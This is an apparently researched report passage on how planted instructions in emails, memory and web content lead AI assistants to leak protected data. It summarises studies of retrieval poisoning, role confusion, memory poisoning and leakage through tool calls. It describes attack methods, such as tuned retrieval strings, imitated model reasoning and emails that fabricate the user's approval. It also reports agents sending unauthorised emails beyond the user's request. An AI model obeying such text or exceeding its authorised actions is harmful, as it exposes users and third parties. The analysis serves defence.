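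Permissions can also be out of date. Some assistants copy files from SharePoint at intervals instead of checking permissions each time a user asks a question. In a May 2026 comparison of Copilot with rival products, Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in the result, reported that the connectors of this type for ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise applied the permissions in force at the last copy. An employee who lost access to a folder in the morning might still be able to retrieve its contents in the afternoon.

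Tidier permissions reduce what an attacker can take from a typical employee. They don't help in the payroll example, because personnel staff need the payroll files for their work and also get a lot of email from strangers.

### Getting retrieved without knowing the question

In the worked example, the email happened to match the subject of the user's question, but a real attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, or when. Ravia considers researching the target and guessing the likely questions, but expects this to work rather poorly. A short email has a single vector, and only questions close to that vector will retrieve it.

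Aim Labs' solution, which it calls RAG spraying, is to cover many likely topics so that some part of the planted text is close to whatever the user asks. This is possible because the retriever splits a long email into chunks and gives each chunk its own vector. Aim Labs used the method in EchoLeak without knowing which embedding model Copilot used. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics, but doesn't give a rate.

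Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured how often planted text gets retrieved. Most earlier experiments did not measure this. In some, the user asked about the latest email, which was the planted one, and in others the document store contained only planted text. Those experiments show how a model responds to planted text, but not whether retrieval would put that text in its context window.

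Chang and colleagues used 11 public collections for testing search engines, each with between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. They picked 100 questions per collection, added one planted document for each question, and checked whether it was among the five closest matches. The simulated attacker could not see the collection or the inner workings of the embedding model, but could submit text to the model and get vectors back.

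They compared three versions of the document. One contained only the attacker's instructions, and another put the user's question before them. The third began with a short string, ten tokens by default, which an automated search had tuned to bring the document's vector close to the question's.

The instructions alone never reached the top five in any collection. Adding a tuned string of five to ten tokens put the document in the top five almost every time in seven of the 11 collections. Harder collections needed about 15 tokens, and the success rate was then typically above 80%. Repeating the question worked less well, succeeding only about 20% of the time in one collection. Tuning a string for one question cost about $0.21 with OpenAI's embedding model. In another test, on one collection of financial questions, the attack worked on all eight embedding models, and the larger and newer ones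 were no safer.

The size of a collection made no visible difference to whether the attack succeeded, but how closely the genuine documents matched the question did. In MS MARCO, the largest collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the question of about 0.82 where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. In the worked example, the corresponding document was the canteen menu, and the planted text had to exceed its similarity of 0.60.

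The ordinary planted text that was "never retrieved" consisted of bare instructions that had nothing to do with the questions, so a search engine would be expected to pass over it. The payroll email is about leave pay, and the version that repeats the question matches the question more closely. Chang and colleagues also tested this approach on the emails of one employee of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose internal mail became public. For most of their attacks, repeating the question put the planted email in the top five results every time. The exception was an attack meant to spread from one mailbox to another, where repeating the question worked 56% of the time with GPT-4o. Retrieval is a real barrier to text on the wrong subject, but it seems to be a low one for text on the right subject in one person's mail.

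In the mailbox experiment, the theft required retrieval of the planted email, but how often it then succeeded depended on the system's design. An AI model wrote ten questions that the Enron employee might plausibly ask, and the researchers planted one email for each and repeated every test five times. In one test, the planted email was designed to make several GPT-4o agents working together run a program that sent out the user's SSH keys, credentials for logging in to other computers. The most effective version of the email, which combined a tuned string with the question, succeeded in 80% of runs. Similar attacks on a single GPT-4o agent succeeded in only 2 to 4% of runs, although the email reached the top five just as reliably.

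These rates are limited evidence, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and ten questions about one person's mail is a small sample. The stolen keys were files on the computer, not text in the context window, so stealing them was not a scope violation by Aim Labs' definition, even though the email reached the model by the same route.

The attacker also has to know something about the target. Each string is tuned for a particular question, but rephrasing the question lowered the retrieval rate by less than 10% in most collections. The agents often rewrote the user's question before searching, and the search still retrieved the planted email. The embedding model matters more than the wording. Strings tuned on a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family reached the top five only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model, while strings tuned on OpenAI's model averaged 74% on other models. Chang and colleagues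 found that three simple defences at the retrieval stage gave no lasting protection once the attacker adapted to them. But they didn't test hybrid search or a reranker, so their near-perfect rates apply to plain vector search and may be too high for commercial products.

Even a low retrieval rate offers less comfort than it appears to. Let *C* be the event that the planted text and the protected data are in the context together. The chance that the planted text causes a leak on a given question is

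P(leak) = P(*C*) × P(leak | *C*)

Suppose retrieval returns the planted email alongside protected data for only 5% of the employee's questions, and the assistant leaks the data in 90% of those cases. The chance of a leak is then 4.5% per question. But the email stays in the mailbox, so the attacker can wait. If the questions are independent, the chance of at least one leak over 50 questions is 1 − 0.955⁵⁰, or about 90%.

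### When a test finds no leaks

A security test can go wrong if the planted text never enters the context, because P(*C*) in the same formula is then zero and no model will leak, however readily it follows planted instructions. This happened in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026), a study of agents with persistent memory, which is a store of notes that an agent keeps from one conversation to the next. In the attack, a planted document is written to look like a company rule about outgoing email. The agent saves the rule in its memory during one session and follows it in a later one by sending an email to the attacker.

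Leong first screened 21 models from leading AI companies with ten runs each. The document store was empty, so when the agents searched it for company rules, as the user had asked, they found nothing and never read the planted text. None of them sent the attacker anything in 210 runs. That would normally put the true rate below about 1.4% with 95% confidence, but these runs did not test whether the models would follow the planted text.

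Leong then loaded the planted document into the store and tested again. Five models that had not leaked in the first screen now did. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in one run of ten, Gemini 2.5 Pro in five, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and o3-mini in all ten.

The two tests differed by a software fix as well as by the document. The figures above come from October 2026, when Leong repeated the loaded test after fixing a bug that had discarded the text of the saved rule. In an earlier loaded test, with the bug still present, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leaked in 95% of 40 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 22.5%, so loading the document was enough to make both models leak. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not leak in the earlier test, and its single leak in the later one could be due to the fix or to chance.

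This led Leong to propose a rule for testers called the Retrieval-Fidelity Criterion. A test of a retrieval system is valid evidence about memory poisoning only if the agent can retrieve the malicious document through the channel it would use during a real attack. Leong wrote the rule for agents with memory, but the reasoning applies equally to the payroll assistant. A vendor who tests the assistant on a mailbox with no planted email learns only whether it leaks when nobody attacks it.

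A test can also overstate the risk. Leong's loaded store held just three documents, two of them planted, and in the main experiments nearly every search asked for enough results to return all three. Ten leaks in ten runs therefore show that the model reliably follows this planted text once it has read it, but not that a firm with a million documents would lose data on every question. Chang and colleagues measured the retrieval step that Leong took for granted, but they used different models and a different kind of search, so multiplying the two studies' rates would not give a meaningful estimate of risk.

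Leong also found that some models' zero leak rates were not evidence of resistance. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never leaked in 40 runs each, even with the planted document loaded and the attacker's address saved in memory in most runs. But the final task asked only for a draft, and these models sent almost no email to anyone. When Leong supplied the content for an email and asked the models to send it to a colleague, GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6. This exploratory follow-up changed both the content and the request, so it can't show which change mattered.

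A tester can avoid these mistakes by recording what was in the context on every run and whether the task gave the model an occasion to send anything out. Runs without the planted text or the protected data belong in an estimate of P(*C*), but they don't measure how the model behaves under attack. For example, a vendor might report that its assistant leaked in only 3 of 100 simulated attacks. If the search retrieved the planted email in only four of those runs, the assistant leaked in three of the four runs where the attack could have worked.

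## Why the model obeys text it was given as data

Retrieval has put the stranger's email and the payroll memo in the model's context window. If the model follows the instructions planted in the email, it treats part of its data as a command.

### Attention has no term for authorship

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token in the context and revises the lists in a series of layers. Attention is the step in which one token's numbers draw on those of other tokens. In each layer the model computes three shorter lists for every token, called its query *q*, key *k* and value *v*. Token *i* then receives

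output(*i*) = Σⱼ *α*(*i*, *j*) *v*(*j*)

where the weight on each token *j* is

*α*(*i*, *j*) = exp(*q*(*i*) · *k*(*j*) / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*(*i*) · *k*(*m*) / √*d*)

Here *d* is the number of entries in a key, and both sums run over token *i* and the tokens before it. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values.

Suppose the model is about to write the next word of its answer, and consider just three earlier tokens. The one from the system prompt has a score (the number inside the exponential) of 1, and the ones from the memo and the stranger's email each have a score of 2. The exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 7.39, which give weights of 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42. If the payroll office had sent the same email, token for token, the weights would be the same, because the formula has no term for who wrote a token or who may read it.

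Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, make the point by splitting the sum into a part from trusted tokens and a part from untrusted ones. The model adds both parts into the same list of numbers, so it doesn't keep them separate. A transformer's one built-in restriction stops a token from drawing on later tokens, but it applies regardless of who wrote them.

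A model can learn to treat text differently depending on its source. The markers around a retrieved document are also tokens, and through attention they can influence how the model represents the words inside. But the model has to learn this distinction from examples, and nothing in its design enforces it.

### What instruction training rewards

A model first learns only to continue text. Ye and colleagues point out that such a model might respond to a simple sum by writing another sum. Developers therefore train it further on requests paired with good responses. This training adjusts the same weights that process every other token, so a model that learns to follow users' requests can also follow a request in a document.

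The training examples may do little to stop a model from obeying requests in the documents it is given. If the documents in those examples rarely contain requests, a model that follows any request-like text gets the same reward as one that checks where the request came from. The two models behave differently only when a document asks for something the user did not.

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, tested that situation without an attacker. They asked models to do tasks such as translating or summarising a text. In the text they put three harmless notes that looked like requests, of the kind editors and software leave behind. A model passed only if it did the task properly and acted on none of the notes. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, the pass rate fell from 66% for the smallest model to 38% for the largest.

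Su and colleagues attribute the fall to larger models over-interpreting stray text. They compared perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is according to a model, for wrong answers that followed the notes and for correct answers. The wrong answers had 2.24 times the perplexity of the correct ones in the smallest model but only 1.30 times in one with 32 billion parameters. Part of that narrowing may be an artefact, because the largest Qwen3 model wrote the wrong answers and the bigger models in its family may assign lower perplexity to its wording. Size also does not fully explain the fall, since reasoning improved the scores of the three Qwen3 models that use only part of their network for each token.

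### Measuring the role a model assigns to text

These results show how models respond to misplaced requests but not how they represent them internally. To study those representations, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text and placed each in turn inside the markers for five roles: system prompt, user message, the model's private reasoning, its reply, and tool output, which includes retrieved pages. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal numbers for a token to estimate the probability of each role. Because the words were the same in every role, the probe could learn to tell the roles apart only from the markers' effect on those numbers.

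A token's "Userness" is the probe's probability for the user role, and its "Toolness" is the probability for tool output. Ye and colleagues applied the probes to 200 real conversations, first with the correct markers and then with everything inside tool markers, which is how a planted command reaches an agent. Userness barely changed in the second case, although it would have dropped to about zero if the markers determined it.

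| Model | Userness of users' text, correct markers | Userness inside tool markers | Toolness inside tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The same happened with the model's own reasoning. In a conversation about growing tomatoes, the reasoning passages scored 85% for the reasoning role with correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text. Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" to mean that the model's internal representations classify text by its style, even when the markers contradict that style.

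The study had begun with an attack that exploits this weakness by adding text that imitates the target model's private reasoning and argues for compliance. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time across six OpenAI models that otherwise refused nearly all of a set of harmful requests. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones. When another model rewrote the same arguments in a plainer style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, so the attack depended mostly on style.

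That experiment was a jailbreak, with the attacker as the user. In another, the attacker's command was planted in a web page that an agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise. The command was to send out a file of passwords. The researchers kept it the same but framed it in 212 ways, some of which attributed it to the user and others to a tool. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the command's Userness was lowest and 70% where it was highest. For the imitated reasoning, the equivalent rise was from 9% to 90% across 626 attempts. The researchers measured Userness, and its counterpart for the imitated reasoning, before the model had written anything.

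A frame that claims to come from the user might work for reasons other than its Userness, so Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that controlled for the role each frame claimed. The coefficient on Userness was 6.01 (standard error 1.30). Among frames that claim the same role, a rise of ten percentage points in Userness therefore multiplies the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8.

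This is good evidence that role confusion contributes to attacks, but it can't be the full explanation. In a separate test with agents, ordinary planted commands succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded in 26%. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to models having memorised common attacks, which would leave them vulnerable to new ones. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it as directly as they tested the effect of style. The probes also covered only four open models of moderate size, because outsiders cannot read the internal numbers of the leading commercial models.

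### Requests that look like ordinary business

Planted text doesn't have to imitate a user or a model. In the payroll example, the attacker could use the email to ask, in the tone of any office message, for current pay figures to be included in the response. A person would take this, like the EchoLeak email, as a request to the recipient.

An assistant can't ignore every request it reads, because many of them matter to the task. If a colleague emails that the figures in yesterday's message were wrong and readers should use the new ones, a good summary uses the new ones. If a supplier emails to ask for an answer by Friday, the summary should mention the deadline. Both emails contain instructions, but the assistant should act on the colleague's correction and only report the supplier's request.

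Agents depend on such text even more. *RAISED* (2026), a study of training agents against prompt injection, gives the example of a website that tells the visitor to enter a code sent by email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that an agent banned from following instructions found in data could not learn to use a new programming interface from its documentation.

The exceptions are hard to write down. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor that uses a language model to look for planted instructions, has a rule that treats content from a source the user named as benign. If the user asks the agent to read Alice's email, the monitor should not count instructions in that email as an attack. The rule avoids many false alarms, but it would also let through planted text from anyone whose email the user asks about.

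Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One email in each pair claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, and the other only said that an automatic reply would be fine. Neither contained the vocabulary of typical attacks. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for prompt injection, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

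This comparison is a little unfair to the classifiers, because whether a reply is proper depends on what the user asked for, and only the language models were given the user's request along with the email. When the user asked only for a summary of the messages, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply to 54% of the emails that claimed authority and 50% of those that did not. The false claim made little difference, since the model already went beyond the request about half the time without it.

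### How often current models comply

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, ran one of the more realistic tests. They installed OpenClaw, an agent that works through a person's own accounts and files, on a rented server. The agent had working email, chat, web access and a small cryptocurrency wallet, all under the researchers' control. They planted instructions in seven places, with 12 techniques and five goals. Two goals were to send an outsider private information, either a summary of the inbox or wallet details from the computer. The other three were to switch off security settings, run a stranger's program and transfer money.

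Some combinations were not feasible, which left 169 cases for each of five models. An attack counted as successful only if the planted content affected the agent's actions and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. A language model judged each record, and the researchers also checked for real effects such as sent emails and changed settings.

| Where the attack was placed | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM-5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Kimi K2.5 |
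|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 50 | 2% | 12% | 6% | 20% | 6% |
| Local to-do list | 50 | 0% | 30% | 50% | 34% | 12% |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The email rates, from 2.0% to 20.0%, are the closest to the payroll case. The user asked the agent to check the five most recent emails and reply, so the test did not depend on whether the agent would retrieve the planted text. The rates combine all five goals and are not disclosure rates. They are also imprecise because the samples are small. The 2.0% is one success in 50, and if the cases were independent trials, the true rate could be as high as about 11%. The same calculation gives a range of about 10% to 34% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

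All five models failed in every group-chat case, partly because OpenClaw's code added messages from any group member to the context under the user's role. It labelled emails and files as tool output. Even a model that followed role markers perfectly would have treated a stranger's group message as the user's. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in only 18 of its 169 cases, and 15 of those were in group chats.

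The repository attacks also succeeded at least half the time on every model, but they are weaker evidence that models obey planted text. The harmful instructions were in program code that ran when the agent installed or loaded the package, so the model did not have to follow any text.

All these attacks used fixed wording. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian instead let an AI attacker revise its emails up to 15 times in each of three attempts. The target was an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had not authorised it to send anything. Unrevised emails from their paired set had succeeded less than 1% of the time. With revision, the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by fabricating evidence of the user's approval. The best of these emails, unchanged, worked 63% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 93% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. A low success rate for fixed text therefore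 gives little assurance against an attacker who can see the results and keep trying.

Results on later models support the same conclusion. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3. It compared planted instructions to do something unrelated, such as advertise a product, with planted instructions to give a response close to what the user wanted but wrong or harmful. One example of the second kind is an accurate workshop announcement that also gives the organiser's private phone number.

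Each task allowed three attempts. On tasks such as answering questions from a document, the success rate was 9 to 36 percentage points higher for instructions to give a slightly wrong answer than for unrelated instructions, depending on the model. For harmful answers the gap was 2 to 17 points. Every model was more vulnerable to instructions that stayed close to the task, including in tests with agents.

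That matters for scope violations because the planted text in the payroll example also stays close to the task: it is an instruction to include pay figures in an answer about pay. But the model that wrote the attacks in this study was given the user's request and a correct answer, an advantage that a stranger sending an email would not have.

### Architecture, training or ambiguity

Pant and colleagues blame the architecture. Their argument starts from the fact that a word enters the model as the same list of numbers whether it stands in the system prompt or a stranger's email. They then ask how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's numbers. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

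*P*ₑ = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of numbers and 1 if the distributions never overlap. With a distance of 0.9, even an ideal detector would be wrong 5% of the time.

The overlap is certain for single words, but Pant and colleagues assume it for the numbers that a model computes from a whole context. The result would not apply to a model that learned to keep the two kinds of text fully separate. Measurements by Ye and colleagues suggest that the four models they probed are far from that separation.

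The main theorem also covers less than the paper's title suggests. According to the theorem, no model of this design can guarantee that its decisions about tools and refusals will stay the same when someone re-encodes untrusted text without changing its meaning. This doesn't cover a plainly worded request for salaries, which relies on its meaning. A model that obeyed the stranger in every encoding could pass Pant and colleagues' test perfectly, because its decisions would stay the same.

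Models of similar design fail at different rates, so architecture alone doesn't explain the failures. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models contradictory instructions about format or style, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. The share of responses that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%. In Google's Gemma 4 family, putting an instruction in the system prompt instead of the user's message gave it almost no advantage in the smallest model but a 45-point advantage in the largest.

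The model that scored 10% was Llama 3.1 8B. Balp-Straffon and colleagues raised its rate of following the system prompt from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts by adding a fixed vector to its activations. They did not change the architecture or the trained weights, so the model's design did not prevent it from following the system prompt more often. This is indirect evidence about planted text, because neither instruction came from an outsider and the conflicts were only about style.

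More training helps. Su and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to ignore stray notes, and its pass rate rose from 60% to 75.5% when the task was in the system prompt. It rose by only three points when the text came in a message before the task.

Training against one kind of attack may also fail to carry over to another. Gong and colleagues tested a Llama model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. Unrelated instructions succeeded on 3.2% of tasks, but instructions to give a slightly wrong answer succeeded on 36.7%. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email test, a model with this kind of training sent unauthorised replies more often than the ordinary Llama did, at 88% against 54% for emails that claimed authority. Insufficient training therefore explains the differences between models better than it explains the failures that remain after training.

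Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some of those failures are unavoidable because the task is ambiguous. Suppose an email says that the head of department has approved a refund, and the agent can't check. The claim may be true, or an attacker may have made it up. The agent sees the same text in both cases, so it must pay with the same probability *p*. It wrongly pays the attacker with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the honest claimant with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1 however capable the model is, so an agent that pays only 10% of such claims refuses 90% of the honest ones.

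The proof does not show how often such cases arise, which depends on what the agent can verify. Some of *LivePI*'s results may reflect this kind of ambiguity. In its to-do list test, the user told the agent to complete every item in the file, and one of those items was the attacker's instruction.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also found failures that became rarer or disappeared when the user was clearer. In a test without an attacker, a colleague's message requested one task the user had authorised and an email to an outsider that the user had not authorised. GPT-5.4 sent the email in 34% of scenarios, but in none when the user stated that external messages needed approval. With the same rule, GPT-5.2 still sent it in 12% of scenarios, down from 65%.

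The payroll case is less ambiguous than the refund case. The firm's records already specify whether a stranger may see a colleague's salary, but the model receives only tokens and has to infer from the wording who made the request.

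## How protected data gets into an answer or a tool call

If the model treats the stranger's request as part of its task, it still has to find a pay figure in its context window and write it down. The assistant needs the same two abilities to answer the employee's legitimate questions, which also requires finding the right line in a memo and repeating it.

### Finding data the attacker has never seen

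An attacker who plants text can describe the data they want and have the model find it, whereas Hardy's user at Tymshare had to know the billing file's name to overwrite it. According to Ravia, the EchoLeak attacker used an email to request whatever was most sensitive in the context, without knowing what the context held. Reddy and Gujral likewise describe hidden instructions that made Copilot pick out the most sensitive details.

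A model can follow a request for the most sensitive information in its context because its training text contains many salaries, passwords and medical results, along with signs of how people guard them. In the payroll example, the context contains only the developer's instructions, a rule about leave and one colleague's salary of 61,400, so the salary is the obvious choice. In an engineer's mailbox, the same request might return a password, so an attacker can send one email to many people without tailoring it.

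Ravia gives no figures for how well Copilot chose which data to disclose, and a model might choose something of little value. The payroll email specifies pay figures, so the model is less likely to choose the wrong data.

### Copying, paraphrasing and filling in a field

A tokenizer might split 61,400 into three tokens: "61", a comma and "400". The model writes them one at a time, and at each step attention lets it draw on the memo. Suppose it has just written the colleague's name, and three earlier tokens have attention scores of 6 for the "61" in the memo, 3 for a percentage in the leave rule and 1 for a word in the system prompt. The attention formula turns these scores into weights of 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. The model therefore draws almost entirely on the start of the salary at this step, which makes "61" the likely next token.

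In 2021, researchers at Anthropic described a simple version of this copying in very small models. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention calculations in parallel, known as heads. Some of them, called induction heads, continue text that has begun to repeat. If the colleague's name appeared earlier with "61" after it, then when the name comes up again, an induction head puts most of its attention weight on that "61" and makes the model more likely to write it. The same process then favours the comma, and then "400". In 2022 the researchers reported heads that behave this way in much larger models, though the evidence about how those heads work was less direct. These findings don't show which parts of a commercial assistant would copy a salary.

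Current models can copy text exactly from their context. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* used codes with about 5 × 10²⁸ possible values, so a model that produced the right one must have copied it from the context. Many models did so while transforming the surrounding text. Of these, 116 first revealed the code when translating their instructions into French, and another 67 when rewording them in English. Three models first revealed it in a tool call that saved their instructions to a file.

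The attacker in that study was the user and could keep trying, so the 296 successes do not show how often planted text would work. But the models in the study had to break an explicit rule, and the payroll assistant does not have to. The code was also meaningless, so the study did not test whether a model can judge which item is worth stealing.

Newer models did better. Of the 67 models that did not reveal the code, 17 could not be tested. The other 50 included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is encouraging, but it shows only that these particular attempts failed.

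A model can also disclose a colleague's salary of 61,400 without copying the number. "About 5,117 a month" contains neither "61" nor "400", but multiplying by 12 gives the salary to within a few units. The model could also write the figure in words, translate it, or say that the colleague earns slightly more than someone whose pay is public.

The model may put the salary figure in a tool call instead of an answer. A tool call is output in a fixed format that names an operation, such as sending an email, and supplies a value for each of its fields. The assistant's code then carries out the call. If the employee asks the assistant to reply to the outside email, the model fills in a recipient, a subject and a body. The body accepts any text, so a call that includes the salary still has the correct format. The employee may never see that the salary was included if the screen reports only that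 the assistant has drafted a reply.

### Permission to read and permission to pass on

The employee is allowed to read the salary, and the assistant is allowed to send email, but no rule covers whether the assistant may email that salary to that recipient.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity is one way to think about such rules. In her view, privacy means that information moves in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it, not that it stays secret. For example, a doctor may share what a patient says about an illness with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

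Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, list five features that define a flow of information under this theory: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which sharing is allowed. Purpose isn't on the list by name, but they treat it as part of what makes a disclosure appropriate. The salary goes through two flows in the payroll example:

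| Feature | First flow | Second flow |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The payroll office | The assistant, acting for the employee |
| Recipient | The employee | The stranger |
| Subject | The colleague | The colleague |
| Type of information | Salary | Salary |
| Condition | The employee needs it to administer pay | None that the firm has accepted |

The figure is equally sensitive in both flows, so labeling the memo "confidential" would not distinguish them. The second flow could also be proper if the recipient were the firm's outside accountant.

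Dong and colleagues turn the idea into a test that a program could apply. Let *d* be a piece of data, *s* its source, *p* the purpose of the operation, *r* the destination and *f* the field that the model has filled in. A violation occurs when

*d* is in the context, and *d* appears in *f*, and allow(*s*, *d*, *p*, *r*, *f*) is false

In the payroll reply, *d* is 61,400, *s* is the memo, *p* is answering a question about leave, *r* is the stranger and *f* is the body of the email. Ordinary read permission covers only the first part of the test. Whoever runs the assistant has to define "allow" in advance, because a model that infers the rule from its context may use a version the attacker planted there.

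### A valid call with forbidden contents

Dong and colleagues used this test to study an attack in four stages. First, the assistant's code assembles a context that properly includes private data. Second, the attacker uses text they can influence to claim that the task requires that data, for example to satisfy an audit. Third, the model puts the data in the fields of a tool call. Fourth, the assistant's code runs the call, changes it, asks for confirmation or blocks it. The experiment stopped after the third stage, so it measured attempted disclosures without sending data to anyone.

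The task was to prepare a product offer for an invented customer. The context included the customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, but none of these were allowed in the tool call. The researchers combined six levels of pressure to include them with four versions of the privacy rule, and ran each combination once on each of five models. They counted a session as a leak if the call contained an exact copy of any of the four values.

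| Privacy rule shown to the model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Use as little data as possible | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| The four values are prohibited | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Prohibited for this purpose and destination, whatever a memo says | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
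| All sessions | 62.5% | 45.8% | 75.0% | 45.8% | 20.8% |

Half of the 120 sessions leaked, and the average leak included 3.25 of the four values. A tool call that leaks data can have a valid format and complete the user's task, so checking the format or the result would not expose the leak. Reading the model's explanation would not reliably expose it either. The two DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions without mentioning an exception to the privacy rule, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned one in over half of its sessions.

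The strictest rule reduced the number of sessions with leaks from 20 of 30 to 8, but it helped some models far more than others. Even no leaks in six sessions is weak evidence that the rule works for a model, because a model that leaks in a third of sessions would still have six without a leak about 9% of the time.

Claude Haiku 4.5's low leak rate also understates how often its usable calls leaked data. The researchers could extract a usable call from only 14 of its 24 responses, and they searched only those calls for leaks. They found five leaks in the 14 calls, a rate of 36%.

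Of the 120 sessions, 20 were at the lowest level of pressure, which used empty fields with suggestive names and no text from the attacker. Dong and colleagues don't report leaks by pressure level, but even if all 20 of those sessions leaked, at least 40 of the 100 sessions with the attacker's text must have leaked too. Those 40 show that models disclose data when planted text is present, but only a swap test could show that the text caused the disclosure.

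A smaller experiment came closer to such a test by varying the secret. The researchers gave the two DeepSeek models customers with incomes of $75,000, $175,000 or $275,000, prohibited any use of the income, and checked whether it affected the choice of product tier. The models chose the standard tier in all 60 calls and never copied the income.

Comparing whole calls would have wrongly suggested a leak, because the models varied their wording every time. Calls differed in 58 of 60 pairs where the customers had different incomes, but also in all 120 pairs where they had the same income. When the researchers let the models choose the tier by income, both did so in every call, so the researchers' method could detect an influence when there was one.

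### Leaks that nobody requested

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that a secret can affect a model's output even when nobody asks for it and the model never writes it. The researchers put a random number in the system prompts of eight commercial models and told the models to keep it private. All eight refused every direct request for it. The researchers then asked for harmless things, such as a list of random numbers, and trained a small language model to guess the secret from the answers.

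The best combination of request and decoder recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, the recovery rate from Claude Opus 4.6 was 82%. For eight-digit secrets, the best result was 41% of individual digits, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked nothing measurable from secrets of four or more digits.

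The proposed explanation is that a model avoids the number it has to protect. Imagine a model that picks two-digit strings evenly from 00 to 99 but never writes the secret, 37. In a list of 1,000 picks, the chance that any other given number is missing is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If exactly one number is missing, it is almost certainly the secret. Real models are less tidy, which is why the attack needs a trained decoder. Fairoze and colleagues measure the effect as

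suppression = 1 − P(secret) / P(uniform)

where P(secret) is how often the model writes the secret among numbers of that length, and P(uniform) is how often it would by even chance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.63 with two-digit secrets, so it wrote the secret only 37% as often as chance would predict.

Across the eight models, more suppression went with more leakage (a rank correlation of 0.95). Suppression doesn't explain all of the leakage, because GPT-5.4 suppressed the secret slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 and leaked less. But more emphatic privacy instructions also made the secret easier to recover from Claude Opus 4.6, as this explanation predicts. A decoder trained under different wording got 5% of digits right when the model had a one-line request for privacy, and 64% when it had a long, emphatic policy. The decoder's accuracy on other numbers in the same context stayed at chance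 level, so the models were treating the protected number differently from the rest.

This leak differs greatly from the payroll attack. The decoder must be given the secret's length, and the instructions have to identify the value to protect, whereas the colleague's salary is just one figure in a memo. The attacker also has to collect suitable answers from the victim's assistant and pay to train the decoder. For four-digit secrets on Claude Opus 4.6, the most effective method cost about $5,000 in queries. The leak is not a scope violation because it needs no planted text.

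A filter that searches a model's output for exact copies of known secrets can't detect a secret that the answer reveals without stating it. In one test, Fairoze and colleagues used 178 requests from real users and a one-digit secret, and deleted every digit from the answers before decoding them. They could still identify the secret 61% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 10% by chance.

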